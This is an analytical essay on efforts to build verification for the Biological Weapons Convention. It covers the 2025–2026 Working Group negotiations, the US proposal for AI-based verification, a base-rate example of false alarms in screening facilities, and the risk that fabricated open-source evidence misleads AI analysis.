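The group's chairman, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, proposed to hand the subject to a successor. In the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), dated 1 October, he recommended an "open-ended" working group on compliance and verification, meaning one open to all members. It would study:

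- on-site and off-site methods, and how to combine them;
- mandatory declarations;
- investigations of alleged violations;
- the effects of new science;
- a possible permanent organisation;
- training for experts in all regions.

The draft also encouraged states to try out measures with industry and report the results.

Meyer deliberately included both aims that Zanders distinguishes. The new group would develop measures for "building confidence in compliance, and detecting and deterring non-compliance". The draft is just as broad on standards. It calls for "adequate" verification that satisfies all parties, and for methods that give credible evidence in a "timely, effective and efficient" way. This wording lets governments with different aims accept the same mandate, but it leaves the choice between those aims to the new group.

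Meyer suggested 20 meeting days a year. The support unit estimated the cost at about $600,000, or roughly 30 per cent of the BWC's current annual budget, not including any verification itself. The new group would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032, unless members called a special conference earlier.

The Working Group failed to adopt the report when it met from 8 to 12 December 2025. When the meeting closed, delegates had just reached page 21 of a 29-page draft. Guthrie wrote that Russia had spoken more than any other delegation, and that an observer could not tell whether it wanted a better text or was trying to use up the time. He also wrote that Iran repeatedly reopened points on which no other delegation agreed with it. The annual meeting of BWC members was due to follow and last three days. Zanders reports in *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026) that it lasted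 only one because Russia blocked the agenda.

Members scheduled three more one-week sessions for 2026. By February they clearly agreed on the need for a new group on verification, but not on what it should cover. In CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie describes an American proposal to confine verification to Articles I and II. Many delegations resisted. Some wanted Article X included, and others pointed out that further articles also contain prohibitions. Delegations also disagreed about whether every verification measure must be legally binding or voluntary ones could supplement a binding core.

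In August the United States again raised questions about the words "legally-binding", while India wanted any arrangement to treat all members equally. A Dutch diplomat led small-group talks and found a compromise on what the new body might discuss, using the language of Article I on prohibitions. CBW Events reports that delegates had agreed on almost all of these topics by the end of the week.

The support unit circulated the seventh revision of the draft report on 27 August. By its count, delegates had accepted 93.5 per cent of the text in formal or informal meetings, up from about 75 per cent in February. All of this agreement is provisional, and states can withdraw it if the whole report fails. The parts still in dispute are among the hardest, including the role of consensus in the new bodies, the powers of the annual meetings, trade restrictions, and who may pay into a fund for cooperation.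 Some of these issues have little to do with verification, but disagreement over any of them could stop the verification group from being created.

The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. As of 5 December, the group had not adopted its report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding", according to the UN transcript of the meeting. Guthrie heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum might serve better, and he suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol. States could use it to investigate alleged attacks, but it bans only the use of weapons, so it would not be suited to verifying that a country has none.

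Zanders now heads the chemical and biological weapons programme of Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists and others concerned with disarmament. At the August session, the programme distributed *Vision 2030 and Beyond*, a briefing note he wrote with Maria Espona, Animesh Roul, Miranda Smith and Lizeka Tandwa. Pugwash's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026) lists the note's three pillars as an institution, a verification regime and a capacity to review science and technology. Zanders and his co-authors consider all three necessary to keep the ban relevant over the coming decades.

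Meyer's draft would make very uneven progress on these pillars. It would create the science review outright but leave verification to further talks. States would only "continue to explore" their options for a permanent organisation. In the meantime, the October 2025 version would have raised the support unit's staff from four to seven.

### Must agreement on purpose come first?

Several rival approaches would let states start before they have settled everything Zanders asks. In 2014, James Revill suggested beginning with the least disputed articles and adding stronger tools later. The Arms Control Law blog post *Increasing assurance under the BTWC through biorisk management standards* gives a reason to divide the work in a similar way. Its author separates industry, biodefence, technology transfers, suspicious outbreaks and terrorism, and doubts that a single model can cover them all under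 present conditions.

A modular system would give states experience, and a failure in one part would not necessarily undermine the rest. But the dispute over scope in February suggests that states would struggle to choose the first module. National laws might be the easiest place to start, yet checking them would reveal little about a government's own secret programme. States might also stop after the easy part, as they have done with the confidence-building measures for forty years.

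Jez Littlewood and Filippa Lentzos have discussed an opt-in model, in which willing states accept verification without waiting for the others. This is fairly close to Zanders' position, since no state can be forced into a new treaty and he already expects a smaller membership at the start. An opt-in agreement could take effect without a list of required ratifiers, which removes one of his worries, but it would still overlap with the CBMs. The model's main weakness is that a state with something to hide can stay out. Its absence might attract suspicion, but many innocent governments would also be absent because they lacked money or staff.

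Another option is to limit verification to states with high-risk facilities, such as laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. This would save money and suit the adequate standard, because inspectors would concentrate on places where a violation could do the most harm. But it would conflict with India's demand for equal treatment, and a violator could use an ordinary fermentation plant instead of a high-risk laboratory.

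The International Science Council (2025) proposes grading compliance on a Likert scale, the stepped scale used in questionnaires, to allow for states' differing capacities. A graded result could show a poor country where it needs help, but it risks mixing capacity with intent. A state with weak laboratory security and no weapons might score worse than one with excellent regulations and a hidden weapons programme. The Council also wants states to agree on indicators of biological threats, which would first require them to discuss what to verify.

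UNIDIR's *Verifying the BWC* (2023) suggests a simpler test: verification should be inexpensive, and the risk of detection should make violations less worthwhile. This test assumes that the purpose is deterrence. States that mainly want reassurance, or help with peaceful biology, would judge the same system differently.

The history of the draft protocol supports Zanders' view that states should agree on the purpose of verification before designing a system. Negotiators worked out annual limits on visits while governments still disagreed about that purpose, and the United States could then reject the result as too weak. But states that agree on a purpose may still not know what is feasible, since Zanders admits that nobody knows what a modern weapons programme looks like. Trial inspections might fill part of that gap. For example, inspectors at a vaccine plant could test whether they would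 notice an undeclared fermenter run and how many days it would take them.

Such trials can begin before states agree on a common purpose. This is compatible with Zanders's view that consensus on purpose and objects must come before "a detailed blueprint". The trials could show governments what each level of confidence would require. Before fixing the number of visits or the powers of inspectors, governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

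## Would AI make the Convention verifiable?

In a November 2024 talk that The Trench published, Zanders suggested using artificial intelligence (AI) to analyse data and detect anomalies in routine operations. This was ten months before the United States proposed to verify the BWC with AI. He also listed as possible tools common standards for laboratories and open-source intelligence (OSINT), the analysis of public material such as publications, satellite images and online posts. Common standards would help AI because software can spot an unusual record more easily if all laboratories keep their records in the same way. But Zanders wanted states to agree on a purpose first.

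### The American proposal

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was a surprise because the United States had rejected the draft protocol in 2001 and had been reluctant to discuss verification since.

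Zanders waited for the December meetings in Geneva before he responded on The Trench in January 2026. He points out that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject. Neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan, and the American delegation gave the Working Group no paper on it. Zanders also notes that Trump left his script to talk about nuclear weapons and AI in general, but not about the convention or verification, and concludes that he had no concrete system in mind. How a president delivers a speech is weak evidence of what his government is planning, but the missing documents are much stronger evidence, because officials who had a design would have had good reason to circulate it before a meeting on strengthening the treaty.

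The United States held a lunchtime side event on 15 December. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), promised a discussion of AI and the convention that would start with the question "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the Under Secretary of State for arms control, gave the main speech. By Zanders' account, he suggested that AI could:

- improve the CBMs and help states fill in the forms;
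- flag potentially problematic research;
- monitor supply chains, detect biological attacks early and help to trace who was responsible;
- improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, so that malicious buyers cannot obtain material for a weapon.

Zanders objects that these uses have more to do with carrying out the treaty at home and preparing for an attack than with verification. DiNanno returned to verification only in his last paragraph, where he called for new thinking and did not mention AI. Officials from the departments of War, Health and Human Services, and Energy then spoke about matters such as drug design and tracking pandemics. When a representative of a non-governmental organisation asked how AI could be prepared for verification and how anyone could ensure that it worked, the panel sidestepped the questions.

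Whether a tool serves implementation or verification depends partly on who uses it. A ministry that monitors fermenter sales is enforcing its own law, but an international body could check the same data against a state's declarations. DiNanno had said only that AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures". The side event therefore supports Zanders' complaint that Washington had no verification system to present. It does not show that the tools would be useless in such a system, and Zanders does not argue that they would be.

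He also asks why the Americans chose a side event. In 29 years he can recall only three earlier visits by American officials of this rank, and each time the official addressed the meeting itself. But Russia's procedural objections had reduced the annual meetings of 2023 and 2024 to formalities, so a side event was a safer way to be heard. Guthrie (2025) took DiNanno's presence as a sign of how much political attention the proposal was getting.

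### A vague offer from a former opponent

Zanders names four commentators who cautiously took up the idea: the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, and the analysts James Revill, Glenn Cross and Lucas Fluegel. In a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) argues for engaging with the proposal.

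Fluegel accepted that AI could not close the verification gap by itself, but thought specialists were wrong to concentrate on the technical details. American officials had given tepid answers to calls for binding verification for decades. Now Trump had publicly asked for it in a speech, and Russia had called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel advised diplomats to keep Trump's attention by referring to the speech, even if they had no concrete proposals at first, and then to steer American interest towards things that many members want. For example, the United States could give poorer countries AI tools for biomedical research and for their CBM returns. This would help it meet its duty to cooperate under Article X and would also promote American technology abroad.

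Fluegel wrote this eleven days before the side event and warned that the administration might soon abandon the idea. DiNanno's trip suggests it had not yet done so. Russia's praise meant less, because Russia blocked the annual meeting's agenda on the day of the side event, for the third year running.

In February 2026, the United States proposed confining verification to Articles I and II, which at least addressed Zanders' question of what to verify. But when the August session opened, CBW Events noted only one working paper, from Iran, on attacks against medical and biological facilities. Eleven months after Trump's speech, delegates still had no new American paper explaining how AI verification would work.

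Outside the negotiations, Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026), in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, called the proposal a "significant milestone" and outlined six competencies such a system would need. They want purpose-built systems that outsiders can audit, under constant human oversight. They do not think AI can replace human judgement on whether a state is complying. They also argue that the system's legitimacy depends on multilateral cooperation, which is a problem for part of Fluegel's plan. American software could help a health ministry fill in its forms without much controversy, but Russia, China or Iran would have little reason to accept it as a neutral judge of their laboratories.

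### What AI could do with the data

AI's clearest advantage is that it can process large amounts of material quickly, as the Georgetown Security Studies Review points out. The CBM returns would be an easy place to start, since so few officials read those of other countries. Software could translate every return, compare it with earlier years and with published research, and list the discrepancies. It could also help states write their returns. Bhutan told the Working Group in August 2025 that the main obstacle to reporting was a lack of resources rather than a lack of political will.

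Reading the forms faster cannot supply information they do not cover. VERTIC, a London charity that works on treaty verification, and King's College London studied this problem with a method from nuclear inspection. They mapped the steps in hypothetical weapons programmes, from acquiring an agent to making a weapon, and listed the signs an observer might detect along the way. They then assessed which monitoring measures would reveal those signs. According to UNIDIR (2026), the exercise revealed practical gaps in the existing CBMs. The researchers worked in the order Zanders recommends, asking what a violation would look like before they compared tools.

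The University of Hamburg's *VERIBIO* project, which it runs with the city's technical university, is the closest thing to a trial of AI for monitoring the convention. The researchers want an early-warning system that monitors industrial production without exposing companies' confidential processes. They are using an AI model to detect when the "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain differs from what they expect, which might mean that someone has replaced the declared strain with one that produces a harmful agent. UNIDIR calls this early-stage research and gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

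If the method works, it could answer the drug industry's old objection that inspectors would learn its trade secrets. The task is also fairly easy for AI, because the model is told which strain should be in the vessel. But a company may lawfully switch to a strain with a better yield, and the model would flag that change too. Someone must also collect the data inside the plant, so the method depends on access and cannot find a factory that a state has hidden.

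### Five violators among 10,000 facilities

Searching a whole industry for a few violators is much harder than checking one known strain. The figures in the following example are invented and do not come from Zanders or the American government.

Suppose an AI system screens 10,000 facilities, 5 of which are breaking the treaty. It detects 95 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of lawful facilities. On average, it will produce 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 true alerts and 0.05 × 9,995 ≈ 500 false ones. Fewer than 1 alert in 100 is correct, even though the system classifies 95 per cent of facilities correctly.

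An alert still raises the probability that a facility is a violator from 0.05 per cent to about 0.9 per cent, which is a good reason to look more closely but far from enough to justify an accusation. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly 0.05 per cent.

Follow-up inspections would add evidence that the software did not have. Inspectors can question staff, compare the logs with the equipment and take samples. Suppose that they recognise 80 per cent of the violators they visit and clear 98 per cent of the lawful facilities:

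| | Facilities | Flagged by AI | Still suspect after a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | 5 | about 5 | about 4 |
| Lawful facilities | 9,995 | about 500 | about 10 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 505 | about 14 |

More than a quarter of the 14 remaining suspect sites are real violators, and 14 is few enough to investigate thoroughly. At the draft protocol's limit of 120 random visits a year, inspectors would need about four years to visit every flagged site, compared with 83 years to visit all 10,000 sites without the software. AI could therefore make inspections far more productive, but states would still have to create an inspectorate and give it the right to enter sites.

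The example also overstates how well the system would work, because it places all five violators among the facilities screened. A secret laboratory that appears in no declaration or database would trigger no alert.

### Which threat should the system look for?

Anyone who builds such a system has to decide what a violation looks like. In the July 2025 issue of VERTIC's bulletin, Zanders argues that states have yet to define the biological threats they now face. He asks whether they still picture the programmes of the World Wars and the Cold War, or the terrorist attacks with unlimited casualties that many people feared in the 1990s and 2000s. They might instead be worried about:

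- assassinations and other crimes, which require only small, tailored quantities;
- cyberattacks or sabotage against biological facilities, possibly to release disease agents from them;
- disinformation that could provoke an unwarranted military response;
- techniques that weaken a population's immune system instead of spreading an infection.

He adds that governments concentrate on agents and how science might enhance them, but should also ask which technologies could disseminate them. Governments must then decide which incidents the international community will handle and which it will leave to the state concerned. In his view, the answers will shape the verification system, the organisation that runs it and the help states can expect after an attack.

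The answers would also determine what data an AI system needs. A programme on the Soviet scale would buy large equipment and employ many people, so purchasing records and satellite images might reveal it. A few grams of toxin for an assassination would leave hardly any trace in either. If saboteurs released a pathogen from a lawful laboratory, investigators might learn more from its security logs than from its production records. Developers also have few confirmed weapons programmes to train a model on, and most of those are decades old. They would probably have to rely on anomaly detection, which flags unusual activity whether or not it is illegal.

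AI is changing the threat as well. Ambassador Meyer, who chairs the Working Group, told delegates in August 2026 about reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. The convention covers such viruses because it defines weapons by purpose. But software that compares DNA orders with a list of known pathogens might not recognise them. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) describes both pathogen lists and facility inspections as increasingly inadequate, partly because of AI.

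Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, wants measures that cover the full range of threats, including AI-enabled risks and attacks on agriculture and materiel. That scope makes sense for the convention as a whole, but it would produce more false alarms in a screening system, because with each threat the developers add, more lawful facilities would resemble a violator in some respect. States would therefore have to set priorities, as Zanders asks, even if they had excellent software.

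Whichever threat verification focuses on, the purpose of a laboratory's work remains hard to establish. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) identifies the difficulty of proving malicious intent as the treaty's critical weakness, and proposes indicators of technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. Software could help track these indicators across thousands of institutions, but they would still be only circumstantial evidence of a laboratory's intent.

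### Fabricated evidence and contested verdicts

A system "that everyone can trust" would need data that everyone trusts. Guthrie asks whether governments would train a shared system on classified information, which might then leak. If they withheld that information, the system would rely largely on declarations and public sources, and a violator can manipulate both. He also doubts that states would trust a system if they could not see how it reached its results. The audits that Annett and colleagues recommend might help, but auditors would need to examine the data, including anything a government wanted to keep secret.

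Public sources have become much richer since the protocol talks. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, reports that the Working Group recognised this in December 2023 and noted new opportunities in open-source work and in microbial forensics, which can help trace where a microbe came from. He also warns of a gap between what is technically possible and what member states will accept.

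Fabricated material makes the public record harder to use. In July 2026 The Trench republished Nico Dekens' *Evidence Poisoning*, an article on false and manipulated material in open-source intelligence. Zanders wrote only the short introduction, where he observes that information warfare has accompanied the chemical attacks, poisonings and accusations about biological research of the past decade and a half. Propagandists often plant material years before an incident so that a later accusation will seem plausible. This fits his account of Russia's charges against Ukraine in 2022.

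Dekens explains how a single false claim can appear to be independently confirmed. Someone posts a fake screenshot, other accounts repost it, and a low-quality website turns it into an article. An AI search tool then reports that "several online sources" support the claim, although they all rely on the same screenshot. Genuine material can also mislead. An old video of a riot will pass a test for AI generation even if the caption gives the wrong country and year. Dekens advises analysts to trace every claim to its origin and to treat an AI answer as a lead, never as evidence.

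His examples are hypothetical and concern protests, company executives and threats to public events, but the same methods would work against a laboratory. A government that wanted a rival inspected could plant photographs, leaked documents and complaints from supposed neighbours where an AI system would find them. In the invented example above, false alarms are accidents, but here an opponent would choose which sites they implicated. A violator could also generate enough false alerts about other sites to keep the inspectors busy. Any system that used public sources would therefore have to be designed from the start to deal with disinformation.

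Even good evidence may not settle a dispute. Zanders writes in his introduction that in international forums the truth is "all too often political", even when investigators have followed agreed procedures and used advanced forensic science. A government that rejects laboratory samples will find it even easier to reject the output of a model that nobody can fully explain. Before using such a system, states would have to agree who may order an inspection after an alert, what evidence would support a finding against a state, and whether the accused could block it.
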